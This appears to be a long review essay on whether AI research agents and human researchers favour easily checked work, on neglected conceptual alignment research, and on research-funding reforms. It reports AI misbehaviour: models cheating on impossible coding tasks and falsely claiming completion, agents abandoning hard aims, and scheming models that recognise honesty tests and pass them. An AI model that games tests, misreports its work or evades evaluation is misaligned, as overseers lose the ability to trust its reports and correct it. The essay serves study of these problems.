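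When they removed both mechanisms and repeated the puzzle task, the share of findings recovered fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent, and the average project shortened from 67 rounds to 55.5. Since they removed both mechanisms together, on one task, we can't tell which one helped. The supervisor also holds agents to easy directions as strictly as to hard ones, so the result shows that agents often give up too soon, which isn't quite the same as choosing easy questions.

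One of the self-reviews is more relevant to this question. An agent had been studying how the puzzle-playing AI keeps track of walls. In its self-review, the agent noted that this had little to do with planning, and it then applied its method to the boxes the AI has to push.

Du and Chung also asked an author of the original puzzle paper, which Chung co-wrote, to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75 percent of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 and said they concentrated on minor details. This is the most direct evidence that agents choose unimportant questions, but it is one person's opinion of proposals that compete with their own approach. Human researchers also have many dull ideas, and nobody rated a comparable set of those.

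Sometimes the agents chose well. Du and Chung asked them to investigate subliminal learning, in which a model that likes cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists starts to like cats too. The agents found that the preference often failed to transfer when they retrained the second model with a larger set of adjustable parameters. They also found that retraining only the model's earlier layers fixed this, a remedy that appears to be new. Other researchers had independently found the same failure, though a later study found that the failure disappears with better training settings and enough data.

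### Ambitious aims that agents dropped

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and a $3,000 budget for language-model use, and the papers' authors graded the results. People had set the questions, so the agents could choose only how to approach them.

The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own. But both agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them within ten hours. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried several ways to use a model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

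Both agents ended up defending weak negative results, and the reviewers rejected both papers. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults earlier, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats, and both left more than half of their money unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model and saw nearly all the same problems.

These agents moved away from the harder questions and toward claims that were easy to defend, though no score led them to. This drift is broader than a drift toward checkable work. The study can't show how common it is, because it had only two papers and its reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way.

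Bao and colleagues also had 26 AI models propose hypotheses based on scientists' recent papers. Every model was less likely than the scientists to propose that something has no effect, which makes the retreat to negative results surprising. Perhaps models seldom start with a hypothesis of no effect but fall back on one when their experiments fail.

The same study found that scientists are cautious too. Bao and colleagues asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses derived from their own papers. When scientists decided whether they would pursue an idea, its chance of being true counted more than twice as much as its novelty. An agent trained to please scientists might learn the same caution. Models that reason at length before answering proposed a wider range of ideas, while the others tended to propose similar ones, as Anthropic's alignment agents did when they weren't given separate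 hints.

### How to separate checking from data

To find out whether scientists follow easy checking or plentiful data, researchers would need to study topics that have one without the other. Experts who don't know how much AI a topic attracts could rate how quickly and cheaply someone can confirm a typical claim in it. The number and size of public datasets would measure data supply better than how often papers use the word "data". Researchers could then estimate, across many topics,

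growth in AI use = a + b × data supply + c × ease of checking.

If b is large and c is close to zero, scientists are choosing topics because they have plenty of data. If c is large, scientists are choosing topics because they are easy to check, even where data are scarce. The experts should also rate how important each topic's open questions are, because a move toward checkable topics does no harm if those topics matter more.

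Sudden changes in the available data or in how easily claims can be checked would provide stronger evidence, because researchers could see whether scientists moved into the affected topic faster than into similar topics where nothing had changed. For example, a large release of hospital records gives researchers more data without making it easier to confirm what causes a disease. A new automatic test for a claim that people used to check by hand makes checking easier without adding data.

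With agents, researchers can run a true experiment. They could offer an agent two questions that experts consider equally important, and randomly give one of them a scoring program, a large dataset, both or neither. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing research agents on the same task with the same model and budget, and judging the results by evidence that the agents couldn't use during their search. That advice is about searching for an answer to a given problem, but the same precautions would make sense when testing which questions agents choose.

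Suppose agents normally pick a given question half the time, and a scoring program raises this to 70 percent. With about 93 runs in each group, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Du and Chung's whole evaluation had 50 runs and took more than 3,400 hours of experiments, but each run in this test could stop soon after the agent committed to a question. Researchers would still need a smaller number of long runs to catch agents that pick the harder question and later drift away from it.

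## Is conceptual alignment research being neglected?

Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within hours. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks most people in his field do something similar, and much of the work he thinks they avoid is conceptual. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls research conceptual if experiments and formal methods do little to evaluate it. Such work is neglected only if few people do it and more of it would be worth having. The evidence that few people do it is much stronger than the evidence that more would help.

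### What conceptual work produces

Conceptual work often produces a problem that nobody had stated clearly before. One example is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. In the usual illustration, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its trainers watch through a camera. They train it to say whether the diamond is still there, using cases where they know the answer. An AI that reports what it knows would get every case right, but so would an AI that predicts what a person watching the camera would say. The two differ only when somebody has tampered with the camera, and the trainers don't know the right answer in those cases, so they can't tell the two apart by adding more training data of the same kind.

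No experiment established this idea. People judged it by looking for flaws in the reasoning and asking whether it helped them think about other problems. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argued in 2023 that very little research addressed the core difficulties, but it counted this idea among the researcher Paul Christiano's useful contributions.

Other conceptual work predicts how things will go wrong. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, reviews three such dangers that its author had described in a talk about two years before, in early 2024. In the talk, the author gave each danger a probability of being catastrophic.

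| Danger | Estimate in 2024 | What had happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to make a model misaligned | 5–10% | Larger models showed no sign of it, so the estimate fell to 1–5% |
| Further training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It happened, but in forms that were easy to detect |
| Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, produces an AI that seeks power and hides it | 20–25% | Developers had done too little of this training to test it |

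Experience has therefore tested two of the arguments at least partly. The author still considers the untested one the most worrying.

Wentworth's own research includes the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds will form many of the same concepts because some summaries of the world are more useful than others. If it is true, people may be able to find human concepts inside an advanced AI. A supporter pointed to an experiment in which different neural networks represented even unfamiliar data in similar ways. A critic replied that even if the mathematics is right, advanced AI systems might not rely on these concepts enough for people to control the systems through them. The experiment supports the general idea, but people still have to judge whether the idea will matter for safety.

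### How a field could drift without anyone choosing to

In December 2024 Wentworth argued that most AI safety researchers were working on easy problems instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. He attributes this mainly to a selection process, which he illustrates with two imagined newcomers. One spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. The other works on an easier problem, has results to show, and gets another grant.

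Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between easy and hard problems. Each year, 80 percent of those on easy problems get a result that keeps them funded, and 20 percent of those on hard problems do. After three years, the number left on easy problems is

50 × 0.8³ ≈ 26,

and the number left on hard ones is

50 × 0.2³ = 0.4.

Nobody in this example prefers easy problems or misjudges their value. As Wentworth says, the easy problems might even be the right ones. The selection would look the same if they were, so it can't show that the field is working on the wrong problems.

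He adds two other causes. The head of an AI company who wants to move fast will tend to adopt whichever expert's theory seems to allow it. Researchers may also flinch when they realise that tampering with the camera removes all the usual feedback. They see no way to start, so they find a reason to work on something else. One commenter doubted this, since researchers who point out new difficulties usually earn respect. Another answered that some people used to say openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to earn a living. A third described trying the hard version of the problem several times, alone and without funding, and burning out each time. These are anecdotes, though the last fits the selection process well.

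Wentworth explains why a field might work on the wrong problems, but he says at the start that he takes the drift for granted and won't argue for it there. One of his supporting claims also seems wrong, or at least out of date. He wrote that university clubs had been the main way into the field, but a commenter from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, said that only about 20 percent of its recent participants were undergraduates.

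### Replies to Wentworth

One reply compared his charge to old complaints about neural networks. Many language specialists used to say that networks only imitated the surface of language, so making them bigger wasn't progress toward understanding. People are often bad at telling which work will matter. The commenter recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2 and that an early paper on how models improve with scale went almost unnoticed.

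Wentworth answered that they can sometimes tell, by asking whether a result will still be relevant once other parts of the problem are solved. He also largely exempted interpretability. He said the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times as long as he expects. This is a large exception, because interpretability is one of the biggest areas of safety research.

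Another commenter pointed out that theorists don't agree on what the hard parts are. Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with a similar list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the subject. If most lists are wrong, a researcher who refuses to be distracted by easy problems might spend ten years on a hard one that doesn't matter. The commenter guessed that this has harmed the field about as much as the streetlight effect has.

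A commenter on *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* thinks that machine learning researchers and policymakers, among others, "predictably" underrate foundational work, but that it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental work doesn't help.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* also agrees that people should work on the hard parts instead of leaving them all to automated researchers. Automation will probably be gradual, so the hard parts may still need a lot of human work. People who have never tried a problem also can't judge how well an automated researcher is doing on it. But the work the paper recommends is mostly experimental, such as interpretability and studies of models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. Hard problems and conceptual problems overlap but aren't the same, so someone can accept much of Wentworth's criticism and still want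 more experiments.

### Why safety evidence needs judgement

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give a reason to think that safety depends on hard-to-check judgements, whoever does the research. They consider a developer whose AI agents help decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe. The developer needs a good estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

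Nobody can safely measure this directly, because that would mean giving the agent a chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it did. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of the agent's activations. Someone then has to judge how much can be inferred from a good result on a proxy about the agent in real use. This is a fuzzy task, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues also think that people make systematic errors on such tasks, so asking more people wouldn't average the errors out.

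Automation could make the mistakes harder to find even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. Suppose that reviewers catch nine in ten obvious errors and one in ten subtle ones. An agent that makes 50 of each will have half of its 100 errors caught. If training then removes exactly those errors, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain, and on average reviewers catch only 9 of these 50. The agent makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers now miss 82 percent of them instead of half. (The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe this process.)

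Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test to the model being tested. Current models often make cruder mistakes. The paper cites company figures that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29 percent of the time.

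Most sciences recover from bad judgement because later work exposes it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on the same process, because a developer that wrongly concludes an AI is safe may release it, and the AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the mistake.

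That is convincing if dangerous behaviour first appears in an AI that can hide it. If it appears earlier and more clumsily, people will get some warning. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. How important it is for safety to get these judgements right the first time therefore depends partly on what future AI systems are like, and is itself hard to check.

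### Two tests that share an assumption

Even when every result is correct, people can go wrong in combining them. Suppose that researchers start by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming always passes an honesty test. A scheming model passes one time in ten if it doesn't realise it is being tested, and always if it does. The researchers think there is an 80 percent chance that a scheming model wouldn't realise. It would then pass a single test with probability

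0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

The model passes two different tests. If the researchers treat the results as independent, they calculate that a scheming model would pass both with probability 0.28², or about 0.078. The chance that the model is scheming then seems to be

(0.2 × 0.078) / (0.2 × 0.078 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 1.9 percent.

But both tests assume that the model can't tell when it is being tested. If the assumption fails for one, suppose that it fails for the other too. The correct probability of passing both is

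0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208,

and the chance that the model is scheming is 4.9 percent, more than twice as high.

More tests make the error much worse. After ten passes, researchers who assume independence would put the chance below one in a million. The correct figure is 4.8 percent, hardly lower than after two, because a model that recognises the tests passes all of them. If the researchers instead stop at two tests and investigate the assumption until they are 95 percent sure that a scheming model wouldn't recognise the tests, the chance falls to 1.5 percent. In this example, investigating the assumption lowers the chance far more than running eight more tests.

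Such work might well be experimental, since researchers can study whether models recognise tests. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports signs that models are getting better at recognising them. But first somebody has to notice that the tests share the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. They warn that many such connections will be harder to see, and that a developer with thousands of AI-written papers will have more of them to miss.

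### How many people do it

The best available staff count supports the claim that conceptual work is scarce. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active technical organisations with a total of 604 full-time-equivalent staff. A separate count used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three main machine learning conferences from 2019 through those already held in 2026, and found 2,328 about AI safety. In both counts, the category closest to conceptual research is probably agent foundations, the theory of how intelligent agents should reason and make decisions.

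| Type of work | Staff, 2025 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 657 |
| Evaluating models | 100 | 55 |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do) | 11 | 9 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 27 |
| All technical safety | 604 | 2,328 |

Conceptual groups have about 2 percent of the staff, including the four people at the Alignment Research Center, whose work the list classes as theoretical. Agent foundations makes up about 1 percent of the papers. (The staff figures for each type are totals from the list, and the figure of 55 covers only tests for dangerous abilities.)

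Small counts like these can easily be wrong. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) put one agent foundations group at between 1 and 10 people, and a commenter with inside knowledge corrected this to about 2. The staff analysis lists 5 people in the same group for the following year. Its figures are estimates based on organisations' websites and web searches with an AI tool. A researcher at one university group complained that the group had 18 people, not 10, and that the list left out many Chinese groups and people whose employers don't call their work safety. Even if the true number of conceptual staff were three times as high and the other counts were correct, conceptual staff would make up only about 6 percent of the total.

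A bigger problem is that the analysis gives each organisation one category, so it misses conceptual work done at organisations in other categories. It counts all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability and all 50 at the AI Security Institute under evaluations, although Bowkis and his co-authors work at that institute and their paper is almost entirely conceptual. Counting conference papers is an equally poor guide, because many conceptual researchers publish their ideas as blog posts.

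The data on funding is worse. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links to research across the field but doesn't collect funding figures, and no public source seems to divide spending between empirical and conceptual work. The classified conference papers do show how few funders there are. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. If one funder is that important, its view of what counts as progress could have a large effect on the field. However, a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* highlights the survey's statement that the field is short of talent, not money. If so, a funder offering a grant for conceptual work might not find anyone good enough to take it.

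### Other reasons for the small numbers

The numbers could be small for reasons that have little to do with checking. A good part of the decline is explained by a decision at one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered agent foundations. The staff analysis lists the institute's ten technical researchers as having stopped in 2024, and counts the institute separately as an advocacy group. Those ten outnumber the staff of the three remaining agent foundations groups combined. One alignment researcher, whom the institute had once supported, wrote that when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. The researcher thought this was a mistake, and that the institute had some failings of its own, such as not engaging enough with earlier research.

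Control research is another reason for doubt, because it is mostly experimental yet has even fewer conference papers than agent foundations. A subject that is new, small or published elsewhere will look rare in a count of conference papers, whether or not a machine can check its results.

A 2024 survey by the company AE Studio found that alignment researchers didn't think their field was on track to solve alignment. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* presents this as support for neglected approaches, which the company promotes. But the finding doesn't favour conceptual work in particular. A researcher might think the field is failing because it has too few good experiments, too little time or too few people of any kind.

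### The case against doing more

Some researchers think the field did too much conceptual work for too long. One of Wentworth's critics wrote that the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. Early arguments about dangerous AI relied heavily on analogies with evolution and on simplifying assumptions, such as an AI with unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between its thinking and the outside world. According to this critic, modern neural networks turned out to be quite different.

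Others replied that mainstream machine learning makes the same simplifications. For example, the theorem that neural networks can approximate practically any function allows them to be as large as necessary. They said agent foundations researchers were the ones who had tried to do without the sharp boundary. These replies defend the method, but they don't show that it has produced much that people can use.

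The table of three dangers better shows whether experience corrects such arguments. Experience lowered the author's estimate of the danger from prediction alone, but the author and several colleagues had already argued in early 2023 that this danger was unlikely. Experience therefore confirmed one armchair argument while weakening another. It also showed that training can bring out a misaligned character, as theorists had expected.

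Such comparisons are a little unfair to conceptual work, because a claim stops being conceptual in Carlsmith's sense once someone finds a way to test it. Conceptual work's successes can then be counted as experimental results, while the claims nobody can test are taken as evidence that the field makes no progress. The early arguments about AI risk were overlooked in a similar way. Many experimenters work on alignment because of arguments they read, and in one discussion, a researcher who expects experiments to get most of the credit for reducing AI risk agreed that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had a big impact by raising the problem.

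Past success doesn't show that more conceptual work would be valuable now. That depends mainly on how difficult alignment is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a scale by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme or solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Engineers built working steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has used this and other examples to argue that theory usually follows invention. If alignment is like a steam engine, people can fix faults as they appear, and the small share of conceptual work may be about right. If a single failure could be fatal, they need to know in advance which evidence to trust. The paper argues that the problems so far have been the easy kind, which doesn't rule out harder ones.

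### Checking what is missing

A funder who wanted more conceptual work would still have to tell good work from bad, which includes noticing what the work leaves out. Carlsmith's critic raised this problem in the exchange about nerve cells, objecting that people can't check an AI's assurance that nothing is missing.

One participant suggested a lower standard, under which an AI might only have to mention the considerations it knows about, or do no worse than human researchers at finding important ones. The critic replied that people could still only hope the training had worked, since they couldn't verify it. Carlsmith pointed out that the same difficulty arises with an AI that suggests ways to make other AI systems more efficient, because nobody knows which better ideas it has failed to suggest. He asked why alignment would be *harder* than other research. The two came close to agreeing on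 this, as the critic accepted that companies will need AI that is good at conceptual thinking for ordinary science, and expected training methods that fail for either science or alignment to fail for both.

People can sometimes estimate what is missing by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two reviewers read the same argument separately. One finds 10 serious objections, the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. If the reviewers work independently, the estimated total is

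10 × 8 / 4 = 20.

Together the two reviewers have found 14 objections, so about 6 are missing. But if the reviewers think alike, all 8 of the second reviewer's objections may be among the first one's 10. The estimated total then falls to 10, and the list looks complete. Two copies of the same AI model, or two people with the same training, could easily produce this result, so the method fails in just the cases that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

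Another participant thought the main difficulty was social. Only some people can tell from indirect hints that an idea is right. In biology or geology, they can collect direct evidence until everyone else has to agree. Philosophers can't do this, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others like themselves. Conceptual alignment research could likewise grow without improving.

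Carlsmith accepts that his comparison with ordinary science has limits. In a reply under *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he agreed that research on making AI more capable may well be easier to automate than alignment research. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he adds that philosophy, and ethics above all, may be even harder to evaluate than other conceptual research, partly because the right answers may depend on what people are like.

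## Ways to protect research that machines cannot check

A funder who supports conceptual research may wait years to learn whether it was any good, and may never know for certain. Researchers who depend on funders therefore have a reason to choose work that gives results sooner. Reformers have tried to reduce this pressure by changing how researchers get money, how committees judge them, who reads their work and what tools they use. Most of the evidence on these reforms comes from biomedical research, where experiments eventually show who was right, so it may not apply to work that people can only argue about.

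### Long grants to people

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third. If it had failed, he would have lost his funding, but it worked within four years and won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007.

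Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether scientists take risks like this more often when their funding doesn't depend on quick success. An NIH grant pays for a project that the scientist describes in advance, whereas the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints a scientist and lets them change direction. At the time of the study, appointments usually lasted five years, and if HHMI ended one, it kept paying for two more years.

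The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but relied mainly on the NIH and similar funders. The HHMI scientists had better records from the start, so Azoulay and his colleagues gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI group and dropped 49 people who had no close match. They then measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

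The preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39 percent, and the number among the most cited 1 percent by 97 percent. HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before, which is consistent with taking more risks and hard to explain by talent alone. The keywords on their papers overlapped with those on their earlier work about 10 percent less than the prizewinners' did, so they seem to have changed topics more.

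However, HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random. Its panel may have recognised promise that publication records don't show. The science blog Nintil points out that a simpler estimate in the same study puts the increase in top papers at 43 percent instead of 97. It also notes that the prizewinners published fewer top papers after the appointment date, as they would if some had only been lucky before. HHMI scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar.

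Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at American research universities how hypothetical grants of randomly assigned size and length would change their work. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 percent changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. People may predict their own behaviour badly, and HHMI changed several things at once. Still, the survey suggests that an extra year of funding would do little for a conceptual researcher without tenure.

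Long grants to a few people also cost a lot. Nintil reviews an evaluation of the first 35 winners of the NIH's version, the Pioneer award. Experts rated their work more highly than that of similar scientists with ordinary grants. But the same money spent on ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total. The award is therefore worth its price only if a few outstanding results matter more than many decent ones. Some of the money may also fund work that would have happened anyway, since 80 percent of the applicants who didn't win still pursued their idea at least partly.

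### Reserved budgets and who gets them

A funder can reserve a budget for hard-to-check work so that it doesn't compete directly with checkable work. But reviewers still choose who gets the money, and they may prefer the safest proposals.

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studied 103,164 rounds of NIH grants from 1980 to 2015 and measured risk in four ways, such as how far a scientist had moved from their earlier work. The riskiest tenth of grants was 9.5 to 24.4 percent less likely to win renewal than the safest tenth, depending on the measure. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty may be right, since public funders have to answer for failures. But when risky grants won renewal, patents cited the resulting papers more often, which suggests that reviewers were too strict.

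One cause may be the way agencies combine reviewers' scores. According to *Choose Your Moments*, they typically take a simple average, which works against novel ideas because reviewers disagree about them. A proposal with scores of 6, 6 and 6 beats one with 9, 7 and 1, although two of the three reviewers prefer the second. A funder could let each reviewer pick one proposal to fund regardless of its average. Denmark's Villum Experiment hides applicants' names and chooses by their ideas instead of their CVs, according to Science|Business. This helps unknown researchers, but it prevents reviewers from considering track records, which HHMI relies on.

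Several recent programmes fund alignment theory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that chooses projects partly by subject. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says it deliberately focuses on areas that the AI safety community underrates, including information theory, computational complexity and game theory. The fund also invites people who have never worked on alignment. In 2025 it awarded between £50,000 and £1,000,000 per grant, and UK AISI can provide computing power and an expert to discuss ideas with. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects joined in February 2026, drawing on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics. Each gets $165,000 for one year, with a possible extension.

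Much of this is theory but not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Suppose someone proves that an honest AI will beat a dishonest one in a certain kind of debate. A machine can check the proof, but people have to judge whether the theorem's assumptions describe real AI systems. A fund could spend its whole budget on theorems without supporting any work on that question.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, by contrast, chooses people. Its 2026 fellowships support doctoral students, and those it ranked in the top 1 percent of applicants get up to an extra $40,000 a year for living expenses for up to three years, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. This resembles HHMI's approach on a small scale, but HHMI scientists began to pull ahead of the prizewinners only four or five years after HHMI appointed them. A one-year grant or three years of extra support ends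 before then unless it is extended.

### Judging people without counting

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, asks funders and universities not to judge papers or researchers by journal impact factor. A 2022 European agreement goes further. Its signatories, who work together in the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), promise to rely mainly on expert judgement and to use numbers only in support.

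Some universities have changed their rules for hiring and promotion. Utrecht University, for example, announced in 2021 that it would stop using impact factors. But a committee that no longer mentions impact factors can still prefer people who publish in famous journals. The first signatories of the European agreement have until the end of 2027 to finish revising their criteria once, so it is early to judge the results. Nobody appears to have shown that either agreement changed what researchers study. Someone could test this by comparing what new staff study at universities that changed their rules early with what new staff study at similar universities that changed later.

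HHMI is a more concrete example of judging scientists without counting their papers. Its scientists published an average of 29 papers in their first five years but could submit only five for review. At the second review, having very highly cited papers improved a scientist's chances twice as much as having more papers did. A limit on submissions is easy to copy and gives scientists little reason to split one result into several papers.

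The main drawbacks of relying on judgement are that it takes time and has its own biases. *Peer review* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers varied the risks and weaknesses that mock comments attributed to a grant proposal. The risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than the proposal's strengths did. If a university drops its metrics but keeps reviewers who score this way, unusual work may do no better than before.

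### Paying experts to read

When a machine has checked a proof, someone still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what people asked. Kallel and El Louadi want this to be a named job, with credit and, where possible, pay. They suggest that journals require it and record who did it. They also list six kinds of mismatch that the reader should look for:

| Possible mismatch | What the reader has to check |
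|---|---|
| Order of choices | Whether a constant stays the same in every case or can vary |
| Substitute claim | Whether the claim people care about follows from the easier one that the machine checked |
| New definitions | Whether each one agrees with the usual meaning |
| Narrower range | Whether the statement covers all the intended cases |
| Conditions | Whether the argument that an object meets a condition applies to the object actually used |
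| Models of computing | Whether the statement describes computers and hard problems in the standard way |

The last kind could affect security. One of OpenAI's ten results concerns the closest vector problem, which underlies some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The Lean statement uses 40 custom definitions, including one of a computer. If any of them is wrong, the theorem may have no bearing on how hard the problem is for real computers.

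Kallel and El Louadi also propose four levels of assurance. At the first, only the kernel has checked the proof. At the second, the statements are also in separate files so that others can read them easily. At the third, a named expert has read the statement, and at the fourth, someone has also published an argument that it matches the original question. They put OpenAI's ten results at the second level and the unit-distance result, in effect, at the fourth. They also want companies to disclose how many problems they tried and abandoned, because otherwise nobody can work out how much auditing to expect.

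The proposal is sensible but untested, since Kallel and El Louadi drew their list from a few incidents and haven't applied it to a large collection of proofs. The cost seems manageable for a large company. If a specialist spends three eight-hour days on a statement at $150 an hour, the audit costs $3,600, while OpenAI says finding each solution cost $2,000 or less. The specialist's time is harder to replace, because the people who can do this work would otherwise be doing their own research. If AI companies paid them well enough to audit full-time, hard-to-check mathematics could lose some of its best people. The audits also can't help with questions that have no formal statement.

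Better supervision methods might let experts oversee more work in the same amount of time. Bowkis and colleagues describe two lines of research on fuzzy tasks. One is scalable oversight, which might, for example, split a judgement that people make badly into smaller ones they make well. The other is to train an AI on tasks people can mark, and predict how well it will do on tasks they can't. This resembles one of Carlsmith's proposals.

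Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight methods may fail when pieces of evidence share an assumption, like the honesty tests in the earlier example. That possibility makes it risky for a funder to cut back on human experts now in the hope that AI will soon do their job.

### Tools that leave more choice

Some work is hard to check only because nobody has built the tools for it. Filling the gaps in formal libraries would solve this for fields such as differential geometry, but it would take up specialists' time and wouldn't help with questions that are hard to check for other reasons.

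Well-built libraries can also increase the uniformity that Riehl and Asok fear. Kallel and El Louadi recommend that authors use a library's definitions wherever possible, because readers then have fewer unfamiliar ones to check. That is good advice for auditing, but it gives people another reason to use the same definition. Using a second proof assistant would preserve some variety but would require formalizing many things twice. It might take less work to keep different definitions of the same concept in one library, with proofs of how they are related.

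Research agents need a different kind of protection than scientists do. HHMI gives scientists security so that they can change direction, and 7 of 21 Pioneer winners in one survey changed their plans. Du and Chung's system instead made agents keep to a direction for at least 60 of its 300 rounds, because they tended to drop hard questions too soon. An agent with a bad question therefore has to spend at least a fifth of the run on it. People could reduce this waste by approving the question before the agent commits to it.

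### Protecting work without sheltering bad work

A researcher whom nobody can prove wrong may go on getting paid for weak ideas. In a model by You and colleagues, authors whose work nobody checks put all their effort into making it look good. Machine checking has limits too, since a proof assistant's kernel will accept a trivial theorem. But that theorem is at least true, whereas a bad argument that an AI system is safe could do great harm.

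This is a good reason to check conceptual work, but the checking has to be done by people. It is expensive, as You and his colleagues' measure of cost shows. They divide the cost of a check by how decisive it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a critic spends 20 hours on an argument and the result is only a quarter as decisive as a proof, the effective cost is

20 / 0.25 = 80 hours.

A funder probably can't afford this for every grant every year, so it has to decide when to check.

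HHMI gives scientists time to fail and try again without promising to support them forever. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 percent of the rest at the second, so only about 61 of every 100 scientists would pass both. A scientist's achievements had no clear effect on the first decision but a significant effect on the second. By contrast, the defence research agency DARPA sets specific milestones and might end a project after a year, according to Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V*, which found little evidence about how long grants should last.

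An invented example shows the advantages of each approach. A funder supports 100 projects, of which 20 are good. A review after one year keeps 60 percent of the good ones and, by mistake, 40 percent of the bad ones. A review after five years keeps 90 percent of the good ones and only 10 percent of the bad ones. If the funder waits for the five-year review, it pays for 500 project-years and ends up with 18 good projects. If it uses both reviews, 12 good and 32 bad projects survive the first one. The funder then pays for only

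100 × 1 + 44 × 4 = 276 project-years

and ends up with about 11 good projects. With the money it saves, it could start more projects and finish with about 20 good ones for the original 500 project-years. Early cuts therefore do slightly better, even though the first review is not much better than guessing.

That assumes people propose the same projects under either system. Suppose 2 of every 20 good projects would fail to show progress within a year, and the researchers know this and propose something bad but safe instead. The funder then finishes with slightly fewer than 18 good projects, so waiting is better. Nintil makes the same objection to a published model that recommends funding many projects and ending the unpromising ones early. Conceptual researchers often have nothing to show after a year, so early reviews are especially likely to deter them.

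A fixed term limits how much a funder can lose, but someone still has to judge the work when the term ends. The Austrian programme 1000 Ideas gives risky projects €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, researchers whose projects failed still published new methods or unexpected findings. But a failed philosophical argument can lead to publications too, so a list of papers won't show whether the funder should keep supporting the work.

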